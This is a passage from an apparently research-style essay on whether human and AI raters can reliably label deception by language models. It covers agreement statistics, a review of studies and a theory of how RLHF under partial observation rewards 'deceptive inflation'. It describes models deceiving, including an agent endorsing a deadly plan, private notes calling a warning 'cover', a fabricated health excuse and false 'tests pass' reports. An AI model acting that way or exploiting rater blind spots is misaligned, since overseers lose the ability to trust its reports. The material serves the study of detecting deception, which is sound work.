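A high κ doesn't guarantee useful training data. Reidsma and Carletta simulated coders who made errors, trained a neural network on their labels, and tested it against both the coders' labels and the true ones. When the errors were random, the network did better against the true labels than against the coders'. When the coders overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too, and testing it against the coders' labels could make it look better than it was. This could happen even with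 κ above 0.8 if the real pattern in the data was weak.

The estimate is also uncertain. For the newspaper ratings, Hayes and Krippendorff calculated a 95% confidence interval for alpha of 0.71 to 0.81. They put the probability that the true value was below 0.80 at about 95%, so the raters probably fell short of the customary threshold of 0.80. They add that agreement must be close enough to perfect for the purpose, not just better than chance.

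### High agreement without accuracy

The second pair of raters had a κ of 0.86. Suppose that 20 of the 100 exchanges are deceptive, and that both raters react to hedged wording, such as "this should work", which is unrelated to deception in these exchanges. Rater A flags six of the 20 deceptive exchanges and 24 of the 80 honest ones, or 30% of each. Her labels are correct for 62 exchanges, the six deceptive ones she flags and the 56 honest ones she does not flag. Chance agreement with the truth is also 0.62 (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8), so her κ against the truth is 0.

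Rater B can do exactly as badly and still agree with her. Suppose that of the 27 exchanges both raters flag, five are deceptive and 22 are honest. An exchange with two flags is then no more likely to be deceptive than one picked at random. The raters' labels are highly reliable, but they measure hedging rather than deception. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers may "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

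The developer might notice the problem by asking raters to mark the words that led them to each label, which can reveal disagreements that the labels don't show. The *BAIT* annotators agreed most on which articles contained hindsight bias (κ = 0.63), but the passages they marked for it matched least, scoring 0.33 on a measure where 1 means identical passages. Two raters might similarly flag the same exchange for different reasons, only one of which relates to deception.

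Low agreement tells the developer more about accuracy than high agreement does. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for scoring tests, divides each label X into two parts:

X = T + E

Classical test theory treats a rater's label X as the sum of T, the average label that a large pool of similar raters would give the item, and E, the rater's departure from that average. The theory calls T the "true score", which is misleading here because the whole pool may be wrong. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. If the raters are interchangeable, the correlation between two raters' labels estimates reliability. This correlation equals Cohen's κ when the two raters flag equally often.

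Let Y be the true label. If individual departures are unrelated to it, then:

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability

No correlation can exceed 1, so a rater's correlation with the truth cannot exceed the square root of reliability. This limit is √0.37, or about 0.61, for the first pair and √0.86, or about 0.93, for the second. But the raters who react to hedging have a correlation of 0 with the truth, because their shared tendency T is unrelated to deception.

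The limit depends on the raters being interchangeable. If the two raters in the first pair specialised in different kinds of deception, the eight exchanges that either of them flagged could be exactly the deceptive ones in the set. Each rater's labels would then correlate at 0.78 with the truth, above the supposed limit. The limit also applies only to a single rater's labels, and an average over several raters can do better when their errors are independent.

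### Hit rates, false alarms and reference items

To measure whether raters can recognise deception, a developer needs reference items, whose true labels are known from how they were made or from a full investigation. For example, the developer could build one report from a session in which the tests ran and another from a session in which the assistant knowingly skipped them. The hit rate, H, is the share of deceptive items that a rater flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of honest items that she flags. Both rates are 30% for the rater who reacts to hedging.

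A rater can raise her hit rate simply by flagging more exchanges, but her false-alarm rate will rise too. Psychologists separate her ability to tell the two kinds of exchange apart from her willingness to flag by calculating:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. In this model, each exchange gives the rater some degree of suspicion, and she flags the exchange if her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Deceptive exchanges may cause more suspicion on average than honest ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, she cannot distinguish deceptive exchanges from honest ones.

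Suppose a cautious rater flags 50% of deceptive exchanges and 16% of honest ones, while a suspicious rater flags 84% of deceptive exchanges and 50% of honest ones. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling the exchanges apart. But if 20% of exchanges are deceptive, the cautious rater is right 77% of the time and the suspicious rater 57%. The suspicious rater only needs a higher threshold for flagging, but a developer who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the rater needed better evidence.

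This calculation assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of exchange, which may not be true. It also gives an infinite result if a rater flags all or none of the exchanges of either kind, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly. H and F are therefore worth reporting as well.

Reference items are already common in work on model outputs. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether language models favour their own answers when judging, had three trained raters score each answer and removed raters who repeatedly failed attention checks. A more experienced team also labelled 210 randomly chosen items. The ordinary raters matched that team's labels 91% of the time on average, and all three raters agreed 81% of the time.

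Experienced raters are a good standard for qualities that anyone can judge from the answer. For a non-observable property, they may know no more than ordinary raters. If they see only a report that "all tests pass", their labels can show whether ordinary raters follow the guidelines as experts would, but not whether the report was honest. The true label has to come from how the developer made the item or from evidence that the raters did not have.

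The developer also needs enough deceptive reference items. Six hits on 20 deceptive items give a hit rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. With 60 hits on 200 items, the interval narrows to about 24% to 37%. If deception is rare, only a very large random sample of ordinary exchanges would contain that many cases, so the developer may need to add deceptive items deliberately. The developer can still compare H and F with those from ordinary work if the items are similar and the raters keep the same thresholds, but can't compare accuracy, because it changes with the share of deceptive items.

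Giving a rater the same item twice measures her consistency with herself, which Hayes and Krippendorff call stability. If she changes her label a week later, carelessness or indecision probably explains some of her disagreement with others. If she repeats her own labels but consistently differs from a colleague, the two are more likely to have different definitions, thresholds or evidence. However, she may repeat a label only because she remembers it, and a rater who consistently treats hedging as a sign of deception will be stable even when her labels are wrong.

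### Giving raters the same items with different evidence

Interpreting any of these figures requires a record of what each rater saw. For example, Landis and Koch compared two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans. Each had examined only the patients in his own city, but both later used patient records to classify everyone in both groups. They agreed on about 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients, which gives κ values of about 0.21 and 0.30.

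The Winnipeg neurologist considered 84 of the Winnipeg cases certain, while his colleague considered only 44 certain. The Winnipeg neurologist may have remembered something from the examinations that was missing from the records, or he may have been more willing to make the diagnosis. For the New Orleans patients, whom he had not examined, the counts were much closer, at 11 and eight. That fits the memory explanation, but the two groups of patients also differed, so the figures cannot show which explanation is right.

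An experimenter can avoid this by randomly assigning which raters see which evidence. For each exchange, some raters see only the chat, and others also see the log. A rater can work in both conditions but should see each exchange in only one, since she cannot forget a log she has already read. Raters should all get the same instructions and work independently. The experimenter should also record whether they opened the log, because raters may not read the evidence they are given.

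Suppose the raters with the chat flag 30% of both deceptive and honest exchanges, while those with the log flag 75% of the deceptive ones and 12.5% of the honest ones. Then d′ is 0 for the first group and about 1.8 for the second. Since chance decided who got the log, the difference probably comes from the log and not from better raters. If d′ were 0 for both groups, the log might not contain what the raters needed, or they might not understand it. The experimenter could test the second possibility by giving some raters a summary of the relevant commands.

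Giving raters the log could make their labels more accurate but lower their agreement (κ). Raters with only the chat might all react to the same wording, while raters with the log have to decide whether an unsupported claim was also deceptive. A developer who measured only agreement would see κ fall and remove the log.

### The ceiling set by the evidence

Even a perfect reasoner can be only as accurate as the evidence allows. Let p be the probability that an exchange is deceptive, given everything the rater can see. Her best choice is to answer "deceptive" if p is above one half and "honest" if it is below. She will be right with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so her highest possible average accuracy is:

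E[max(p, 1 − p)]

E is the average over all the exchanges. If 20% are deceptive and the rater has no evidence about which ones, p is 0.2 every time. She can reach 80% accuracy by always answering "honest", but she will find no deception, so her hit rate is 0. Her d′ is also 0 once the counts are corrected. The rater who reacts to hedging knew no more than she does and was right only 62% of the time.

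Now suppose the log shows a missing test run in 25 of the 100 exchanges, and 15 of those 25 are deceptive, so p is 0.6. The other 75 exchanges include the remaining five deceptive ones, so p is about 0.07. A rater who flags only the first group is right about 15 exchanges there and 70 in the second group, so the ceiling on accuracy is 85%. The raters in the experiment whose hit rate was 75% did this. Better training could not improve their accuracy, because the log doesn't distinguish deceptive exchanges from honest ones within each group. If their accuracy had been only 70%, training might have helped.

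Weak evidence may leave this ceiling unchanged. If only ten of the 25 suspicious exchanges had been deceptive, p would have been 0.4 for that group, and "honest" would still have been the best answer for every exchange, so the ceiling would have remained 80%. A rater who flagged all 25 would be right only 75% of the time, but she would find half of the deceptive exchanges, and her d′ would be about 0.9.

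Whether she should flag them depends on how bad each kind of error is, and the formula weights both kinds equally. If missing a deceptive exchange is four times as bad as accusing an honest one, flagging is the better choice whenever p is above 0.2. Her labels would then be less accurate overall but more useful to the developer.

The developer has to estimate p from reference items, by grouping those that look alike to the rater and counting how many in each group are deceptive. The result depends on the grouping. If raters notice a clue that the developer overlooked, such as an implausibly short running time in the log, they may do better than the estimated ceiling. If the groups contain only one or two items each, almost every p will come out near 0 or 1, and the estimated ceiling will be much too high.

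## Do raters agree about deception, and are they right?

Published figures for agreement among raters about deception and manipulation range from moderate to very high. The lowest comes from students who read only transcripts, and the highest from specialists who also read what the model had written privately. The specialists' extra evidence may explain the difference, but the studies also used different raters, questions and kinds of conversation. Most of them measured agreement but not accuracy.

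*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) studied manipulation between people, using 220 conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, in which contestants compete by forming and breaking alliances. Five students read each conversation and decided whether it contained manipulation. Those who said yes also identified how, choosing from 11 techniques, including shaming and feigning innocence.

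In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) wanted reliable labels for testing an automated deception detector. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a language model, 600 scenarios that pressured it to deceive, and told it to write a "thought" before each response. Two researchers who specialise in deception by language models then labelled every thought and every response.

Two other teams used games. In *Four Bridges*, by Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), four models choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to a player who doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room", where a player loses a point. Only one player, the informed agent, is told which room that is. For *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of the game Among Us inside Minecraft. Two of the eight players are "imposters" who secretly kill the others and try to talk their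 way out of suspicion at meetings.

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied manipulation in conversations between a language model and a second model playing a user. They hired 14 people with university degrees, paired them, and had each pair score 240 conversations for 15 manipulation strategies.

| Study | Raters | What they saw | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | Five students | Transcripts of people talking | Is there manipulation, and of which kinds? | Fleiss' κ 0.43 |
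| Cai and colleagues | Two specialists | Scenario, the model's thought and its response | Is the thought deceptive? Is the response? | Cohen's κ 0.87 for thoughts, 0.84 for responses |
| Casey and colleagues | Three annotators | Messages, votes and the location of the death room | Which of eight kinds of behaviour did the informed agent show? | α 0.71 |
| Ahn and colleagues | Two of the game's developers | Full game logs | Which deceptive acts did each imposter commit, and when? | Cohen's κ 0.79 |
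| Yue and colleagues | 14 graduates, in pairs | Conversation and the model's private thoughts | How strong is each of 15 strategies, from 0 to 10? | Raters used the scale very differently |

### When the facts of the game decide the label

The table seems to support the hypothesis that raters agree more when they can see private reasoning, hidden roles or logs, or when they apply a mechanical rule. The games show why this is plausible.

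In one round of Four Bridges, Claude Sonnet 5 was the informed agent and knew that the south room was deadly. Another player had agreed to go there without knowing this. Claude wrote, "Confirmed, I'll take [West]. Good luck everyone!" The same message would be honest from a player who didn't know about the danger. Under the rubric, Claude's message is deceptive because the informed agent endorsed a plan that sent someone to the deadly room and gave no warning. A rater could not tell these cases apart from the chat alone, but could use the rubric to classify the message if they also knew the sender's role and which room was deadly.

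The imposters' roles have a similar effect in Among Us. Imposters have no real tasks, so an imposter who stands at a wiring panel as an ordinary player would is pretending to do a task. Imposters also have to attach a private note to some of their actions, stating the action's purpose, and Ahn and colleagues use these notes as evidence for the labels. Their raters therefore rarely had to decide whether an imposter was deceiving anyone, and mostly had to decide which of 23 types of deception it was using.

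The scenarios in DECOR also often include the truth. In one, the model has to act as a celebrity's publicist and "fabricate a health-related excuse" for missed appearances. DeepSeek-R1 planned an excuse vague enough to be hard to check, then wrote a tweet about exhaustion and doctor's orders. Unlike a fan who sees only the tweet, anyone who has read the scenario knows that the excuse is false and why the model gave it.

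A study can also be designed to leave the rater almost nothing to judge. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 models in simple two-player games. The model chooses option A or option B, then sends the other player a message about its choice. Labelling a trial requires only working out which option the message names and checking whether it matches the recorded choice.

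Taylor and Bergen chose this label because they consider it unsettled whether attributing intentions to language models is useful. They borrow a definition from research on animals, under which a false signal is deceptive if the sender would benefit when the receiver acts on it. A mismatch is therefore deception in a competitive game, where misleading the opponent wins points, but not in a game where every outcome is worth zero. They also ran a version in which the other player had already chosen, so the message could not affect the result. Comparing these conditions, with 144 trials in each, shows whether a model misrepresents its choice more often when doing so would benefit it, which no single label can show.

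This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it covers only one kind of deception. It misses a player who misleads with a true statement, and it gives the same label to a model that lies and a model that loses track of its own choice.

### Disagreement among raters who had the evidence

The results within each study limit how much the hypothesis explains. The two specialists in DECOR had the same kind of evidence for every scenario, yet their agreement about responses was 0.93 in scenarios about the economy, 0.91 in healthcare and only 0.55 in education. Education supplied only a fifth of the scenarios but 26 of the 49 responses on which they disagreed.

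Cai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling strategic vagueness from the simplification teachers use. A simplified explanation leaves things out and may be strictly false, and raters have to decide when that becomes deceptive. Knowing more facts about the scenario doesn't settle the question, because raters disagree about where to draw the line.

Base rates don't explain the low figure for education either. The raters' final labels marked 42.5% of the education responses as deceptive, which is close to an even split, and the specialists agreed on 78% of all the education responses. The rarity of deception lowers κ more for the thoughts. The specialists agreed on 88% of the education thoughts, but only 23% were labeled deceptive, and κ was 0.68. With an even split, the same rate of agreement would have given a κ of about 0.77.

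CogManip is a more serious counterexample. Its raters saw the model's private thoughts in every turn, and these were unusually informative because the prompt included a hidden objective, a description of the user's weaknesses and an instruction to write down a plan for reaching the objective. But some raters' total scores ranged from 0 to 120, out of a possible 150, and even the two raters in a pair had different scoring habits.

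The raters probably did not differ much over whether the model had a plan, since the prompt called for one. They had to decide how manipulative the plan was and how much of it reached the user. The AI judge that scored the same conversations was instructed to count even one superfluous sentence of empathy as manipulation if the model planned it. A rater who applied that standard strictly would find manipulation almost everywhere, while one who thought of manipulation as something serious would give many zeros.

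To compare these scores, Yue and colleagues rescaled each rater's totals to the same average and spread. This is reasonable for ranking conversations from least to most manipulative. But it discards each rater's view of how much manipulation there was overall, and a developer who wants to train on a category label needs to know which conversations count as manipulative.

People can apply even mechanical rules differently. Casey and colleagues wrote a program that assigns each round to one of eight categories, such as "Disclosed" for an agent that names the death room and "Lured" for one that proposes it to somebody else. Three annotators applied the same rules by hand to 24 rounds and matched the program on 18, 20 and 23. Most mismatches involved whether the informed agent or another player had first suggested sending someone to the death room, or whether a deceptive act still counts after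 the agent later gives a warning. The rules answer both questions, so at least some annotators misapplied them or read the messages differently.

When Casey and colleagues merged the categories into honest, mixed and deceptive, agreement rose only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.76. They describe their reliability as tentative by Krippendorff's thresholds. The annotators no longer had to separate luring from withholding, but they still had to decide whether an agent that did something deceptive and something honest counted as mixed.

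Taking private reasoning into account could have lowered agreement here. In another round, Claude Sonnet 5 told the others, "My gut says [South] feels risky", and suggested that they all avoid the room. It was the death room, so the warning was true and useful. In its private notes, Claude had called the gut feeling "plausible cover" for what it knew. Under the rubric, which excludes private notes, the behaviour counts as honest. If the annotators had considered the notes, some might have objected that Claude was deceiving the group about how it knew, while others might have kept the label "honest" because Claude was trying to protect the group.

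Casey and colleagues left the notes out because the model is prompted to write them and may detect that someone is recording them. The "thoughts" in DECOR and CogManip have the same weakness because the model was also prompted to write them.

A narrower version of the hypothesis fits these results better. Raters agree when recorded facts and a clear rule together determine the label. Seeing the model's reasoning helps when the label depends on what the model knew or planned, but raters can't learn from it how much vagueness or pressure is acceptable.

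### Why the studies are hard to compare

None of these studies randomly assigned raters to see more or less evidence, so the differences in the table have several possible causes.

Expertise is the most obvious explanation for the differences in agreement. The raters with the lowest κ were students, and those with the highest were researchers in the field. Khanna and colleagues gave their students training sessions, examples and a manual, but the specialists in DECOR had probably spent years thinking about the same distinctions. They may also have learned from the same literature to make those distinctions in the same way. If so, their agreement is poor evidence of how a large pool of hired raters would label the same responses.

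The two developers who labelled the Among Us logs had even more in common. Ahn and colleagues used them because outsiders would struggle to interpret the logs. The developers first worked separately, and each invented a set of labels, one with 23 types of deception and the other with 28. They then matched the two lists, merged finer types into broader ones and dropped a type that only one of them had used. The κ of 0.79 measures their agreement after these changes. They might have agreed less if they had had to use each other's original labels.

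Ahn and colleagues tested whether an outsider would see the same behaviour. A doctoral student who had not seen their labels studied five games and produced 16 categories. Eight of the 23 original types matched one of the student's categories exactly, seven fell within broader categories, four overlapped partly, and four had no counterpart, mostly because they were rare. This suggests that the researchers didn't just invent the main types, but it doesn't show that the student would have applied them to the same moments.

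How hard deception is to label also depends on the situation. Researchers wrote the scenarios in DECOR to provoke deception. A model that deceives in them often produces a blatant falsehood, while one that doesn't may refuse openly, and both responses are easy to label. A coding assistant's slightly too favourable report of its own work would be harder to label. The conversations in SELF-PERCEPT were not scripted in this way, but a language model had selected them by searching for signs of manipulation. Some conversations in the non-manipulative half may therefore have looked suspicious at first, which would make the task harder than labelling ordinary talk.

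The games also make it easier for raters to agree by limiting what can happen. There is one death room and a short list of choices. In Among Us, the rules assign the deceivers. An ordinary conversation has no assigned roles, and a user may have several interests, some of which a model could serve while harming others.

Several of the figures also rest on few items. Casey and colleagues double-checked only 24 of their 392 baseline rounds. For the annotator who matched the program on 18 of those 24, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 55% to 88%. In Lies We Can See, the second developer's labels used in the comparison came from ten matches, with 20 imposters in total. Each match includes many decisions, but their labels are not independent, since a rater who misreads an imposter's plan may mislabel a whole series of moves.

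The coefficients in the table are also not directly comparable. Khanna and colleagues measured agreement among five people, while Cai and colleagues measured it between two. Ahn and colleagues compared whether raters had marked each type of deception at each step, calculated κ for each imposter, and then averaged over imposters. This is stricter than judging whether an entire conversation is deceptive, because raters who mark the same deception at different steps count as disagreeing. Their κ of 0.79 may therefore reflect better agreement than 0.79 on a single yes-or-no question would.

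The materials for a randomised test already exist in Four Bridges and Lies We Can See, where some raters could see only the messages and others could also see the roles and private notes.

### Deception labels and ordinary preferences

Raters also disagree about which of two answers is more helpful, so low agreement is not necessarily specific to deception. The students' κ of 0.43 is almost the same as the κ of about 0.45 for InstructGPT's preference labels in 2022. If the students' κ was calculated from their yes-or-no answers and those answers were split evenly, two students would have agreed on about 71% of the conversations.

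More recent raters have sometimes agreed more about ordinary quality than InstructGPT's did, as in *Play Favorites* in 2025. But the raters in *Play Favorites* scored one answer at a time, so the higher agreement could come from the task or from the selection of raters. The specialists in DECOR also agreed more than InstructGPT's raters did, which is further reason to doubt that deception is always harder to label.

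The same κ can be more worrying for deception labels than for preference labels. Two people who prefer different answers may both report their preferences correctly, because one wants detail and the other brevity. But if two people disagree about whether an assistant knowingly made a false claim, at least one is wrong, unless they understand the question differently or the model had no definite belief. Averaging their labels doesn't produce a compromise that is right for both.

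Some labels may not express a settled judgement. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined surveys that had asked the same Americans about the same policies several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real opinion on the policy and made up an answer because an interviewer had asked for one.

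A rater who has to choose between "deceptive" and "not deceptive" is in a similar position if nothing on the screen shows which label is correct. She may choose based on tone, or on how suspicious she felt about the previous answer. In the data, her label looks the same as that of a rater who found a contradiction in the log.

Letting raters answer "cannot tell" would help more than asking them to label an item twice, which would not expose those who consistently rely on tone. However, some raters would use "cannot tell" to avoid difficult items even when there is enough evidence to label them.

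The students' comments suggest where this might happen. They found it easier to label conversations without manipulation and ones with anger, shaming or persuasion. Khanna and colleagues report that accusation, denial and feigned innocence were hard. Anger is visible in the words, but innocence is feigned only if the speaker is guilty, and a denial is manipulative only if the speaker has something to deny. A transcript may not contain those facts, but the students still had to answer yes or no.

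### What agreement implies about accuracy

Agreement can be converted into accuracy only by assuming something about the raters' mistakes. Suppose that half of the conversations are deceptive, that two raters are each right with probability a about both kinds, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

κ = 2[a² + (1 − a)²] − 1 = (2a − 1)²

On these assumptions, the students' κ of 0.43 would mean that each was right about 83% of the time. Khanna and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote, and a majority of five such raters would be right about 96% of the time. The specialists' κ of 0.84 for responses would mean that each was also right about 96% of the time, before any discussion.

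Shared mistakes, such as raters reacting the same way to hedged wording, could make the true accuracy much lower. The two specialists in DECOR discussed and resolved their 86 disagreements about thoughts and responses. Cai and colleagues call the result a gold standard, but the final labels came from the same two people using the same evidence, and discussing disagreements would not have corrected mistakes that both had made.

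Research on human lies gives reason to worry about shared mistakes. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

The gap between these two rates reflects a tendency to presume that people are telling the truth. With equal numbers of lies and truths, these judges would have believed 57% of what they heard. Outside the laboratory this presumption is usually sensible, because most statements are honest and checking them all would be exhausting. But it leads people to miss more than half of the lies, and a rater who applies it to a language model would miss deceptive answers in the same way.

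Being more skeptical would not have helped the judges much, because they could barely tell lies from truths. They flagged 47% of lies and 39% of truths, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. If 50 out of 1,000 exchanges were deceptive and raters flagged them at these rates, they would flag about 24 of the deceptive exchanges and 371 of the honest ones, so only 6% of their flags would be correct.

If raters this inaccurate made unrelated mistakes, they would hardly agree at all, with a κ of about 0.01. If a group of them reached a κ of 0.4, almost all of that agreement would have to come from reacting to the same misleading cues. Nobody knows whether the students who watched for manipulation on *Survivor* were accurate, so their κ could reflect real skill, shared mistakes or both.

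The 54% figure should not be applied directly to people who label AI outputs. Many of the studies used speakers whom the judges could see or hear, and people hold mistaken beliefs about how liars look. A rater with a written answer can reread it, search for contradictions and look up facts. If she also has the log, she is no longer judging without aids. But a language model has no nervous habits to give it away, and it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. The meta-analysis is the best guide to what happens when raters judge by manner alone.

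*RogueAI* (2026) is a more direct test, because the deception came from an AI and people could ask questions. Over 415 sessions, they were correct 56.6% of the time, barely better than the people in Bond and DePaulo's studies. Asking more questions did not clearly improve their accuracy. But a simple heuristic applied to the text was correct 75.6% of the time.

The heuristic's success suggests that the text contained useful clues. People did badly at least partly because they missed these clues or gave them too little weight. Training might help such raters, but it might also teach them a trick that works only for one set-up, since a model instructed to deceive in an experiment may have verbal habits that a model deceiving for other reasons does not share.

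The result for questions is not very surprising, because a question helps only if a deceptive model and an honest one would answer it differently. If a rater asks whether the model ran the tests, both may say yes. She could ask for the exact output of the test command, but she would still need a way to check it.

### AI judges validated against human labels

Human labels are slow and expensive, so most of these teams also used language models as judges and compared them with people. The results look better than the human figures alone might suggest. Xu and colleagues' deception judge, for example, nearly always matched their volunteers. But these comparisons measure how well a judge reproduces human labels, so they can't show that it detects deception any better than the people did.

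Ahn and colleagues report a κ of 0.71 between their human labels and those of a language model, and 0.79 between the two developers. They take this as evidence that the model can replace human annotators at scale. It is good evidence that the model has learned to apply their categories. However, the first figure covers all 48 matches and the second covers ten. The model also received the list of imposters and an instruction to label only them, so it never had to find out who was deceiving.

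Cai and colleagues built a more elaborate detector, which splits the scenario into separate facts and weights each one by how much it matters. A language model then scores the response on whether it omits, distorts, steers away from or blurs each fact, and the detector combines the scores into one index. A randomly chosen deceptive response has a higher index than a randomly chosen honest one 93.5% of the time.

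By the same measure, the detector did best in healthcare, at 98.9%, and worst in education, at 89.1%. The specialists also disagreed most in education. These responses may be harder for the detector for the same reason they are harder for people. Alternatively, the human labels there may contain more mistakes, in which case a better detector would sometimes have correct answers scored as errors. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

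The same problem affects the results for manipulation. After rescaling, the AI judge's total scores in CogManip correlated with the human scores at 0.459. Yue and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the judge is reliable because the p-value is very small, but the p-value shows only that the correlation is not zero. The judge's scores account for only about 21% of the variation in the human scores. Much of the rest could be noise from people who used the scale inconsistently, in which case the judge might be more reliable than the correlation suggests. The judge might also be measuring something that only partly overlaps with manipulation.

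Using several judges doesn't remove this uncertainty. The three language models in Four Bridges led to the same classification in 346 of 392 rounds (88%), which suggests that the rubric is clear. But language models learn from similar text and may share blind spots, as people do, so their agreement is limited as evidence of accuracy in the same way that human agreement is.

*Confidently Deceptive* acknowledges this limitation in its own labels. A judge that sees the same transcript as a human rater also lacks the facts that the transcript leaves out. If developers train a cheaper classifier on the judge's labels, it will learn whatever the judge inferred from wording in cases where neither the judge nor the people who checked the judge could know the answer.

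Narrower questions reduce the problem. The judges in Four Bridges record only what each message contains, such as a claim that a room is safe, and don't decide whether anyone is deceptive. They don't know who the informed agent is or which room is deadly. A program then compares their records with the game's data and determines that a claim is false if it calls the death room safe.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a related approach in more realistic settings, where one model tries to persuade, deceive or threaten another into approving a flawed proposal. AI graders count a claim as false if it contradicts the scenario's documents or misstates the model's own abilities or access. After each run, the experimenters also ask the model whether it said anything it believed to be false. The documents can show that a claim was false, but only the model's own answer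 addresses what it believed, and a model that has just deceived another has an obvious reason to deny it.

These methods work because the experimenters wrote the documents or built the game, so they know what each model was told. A developer labeling ordinary conversations has no such record. The developer must first find out what the assistant had read and done, and then a judge or a program can compare its claims with the facts.

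## What does a model learn from raters who see only part of what happened?

A rater who sees only part of what happened has to guess the rest when she chooses between two outputs. Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what RLHF learns from these choices. They assume an unusually good rater, who knows what she wants, never changes her standards and can label as many comparisons as the developer likes. Training can still favour a model that looks good over one that does well, because her choices depend on what she believes happened.

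### What the rater thinks a run was worth

The theory describes a complete run by its state sequence, s, which includes everything that happened, even what the rater doesn't see. The run's true return, G(s), is its total value to the rater over all its steps. She sees only an observation, o, such as a log, and different runs may produce the same log. Her belief, B(s | o), is the probability she gives to run s after seeing o.

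To judge a log, she averages over the runs that could be behind it. If she thinks a log has a 70% chance of coming from a run worth 10 points and a 30% chance of coming from one worth −10, she expects 4 points. In general, the apparent return of a run s that she sees as o is:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

The sum covers every run s′ that the rater thinks possible. Two runs that look the same to her always have the same apparent return, even if one succeeded and the other was a disaster.

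When she compares two runs, she compares their apparent returns, so the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β[G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)])

The more reliably she picks the run with the higher apparent return, the larger β is.

Standard RLHF treats each choice as if the rater had seen both runs in full. It infers the difference between two runs' scores from how often each is preferred. If she had seen everything, these would be differences in true return, which are enough to find the best policy. But she saw only the logs, so the same calculation recovers G_obs. More labels from her, or from other raters with the same view and beliefs, don't change this. Methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference labels have the same problem.

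The developer wants the policy with the highest average true return, J, but training optimizes for the highest average apparent return, J_obs. Both are averages of G, the true return of a run. J weights each run by how often it happens, while J_obs weights it by how strongly the rater believes, on average, that it happened. A policy can therefore raise J_obs by making good runs happen or by making the rater believe that they did.

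The rater can't always prevent this by choosing differently. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions, a, b and c, in which no set of labels would train the policy to prefer c, even though c is the best on average. Action c occasionally goes wrong and produces the same result as a, which the rater can recognise. Otherwise it looks exactly like b. If the reward model scores the appearance b and c share above a's, the policy chooses b, because b produces that appearance every time. If it scores that appearance below a's, the policy chooses a.

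### Overrated and underrated runs

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return falls short:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For any run, at least one of the overestimation and underestimation errors is zero. A policy's errors are the averages over the runs it produces. If every answer is either right and worth 1 or wrong and worth 0, and the rater always feels certain which it is, the policy's average overestimation error is the share of all its answers that are wrong but that she believes are right.

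A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with another policy, if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher. This means that the rater overrates its work more and the policy does better in training. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower. This means that the rater underrates its work less, but the work is worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning. If the student spends the whole hour on the details of last week's work, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time to discuss what to do next.

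Their main result, Theorem 4.5, compares the best policy with the trained policy. It has two conditions:

- Each state always produces the same observation.
- The best policy maximises J but not J_obs, and the trained policy maximises J_obs but not J.

The trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best policy.

The proof starts from the fact that E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G for every run, since one error is zero and the other is the whole gap. Averaging over a policy's runs gives:

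average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

Under the second condition, the trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the right-hand side is larger for the trained policy. The left-hand side must then be larger too, so the trained policy's average E⁺ is higher, its average E⁻ is lower, or both. A higher E⁺ combined with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ combined with the lower J is overjustification. The first condition is needed earlier in the argument, because standard RLHF would not recover exactly G_obs if the same state could produce different observations at random.

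*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality about a policy's evaluation error, J_obs − J. If the trained policy has a lower true return than the best policy, its evaluation error must exceed the best policy's by at least that difference in return.

Even so, the rater may underrate the trained policy. Suppose actions a and b look the same to her, and so do c and d. Action a is worth 10 points, b −100, c 5 and d 4. If she thinks the actions in each pair are equally likely, she expects −45 points when she sees a or b, and 4.5 when she sees c or d. If d sometimes leads to b by accident, training will choose c, although a is worth twice as much. This counts as overjustification because she underrates c by only 0.5 points and would have underrated a by 55. These numbers are invented, but Lang and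 colleagues give an example with the same structure. They also show that the best policy can be one that the rater overrates.

### Hiding a failed installation

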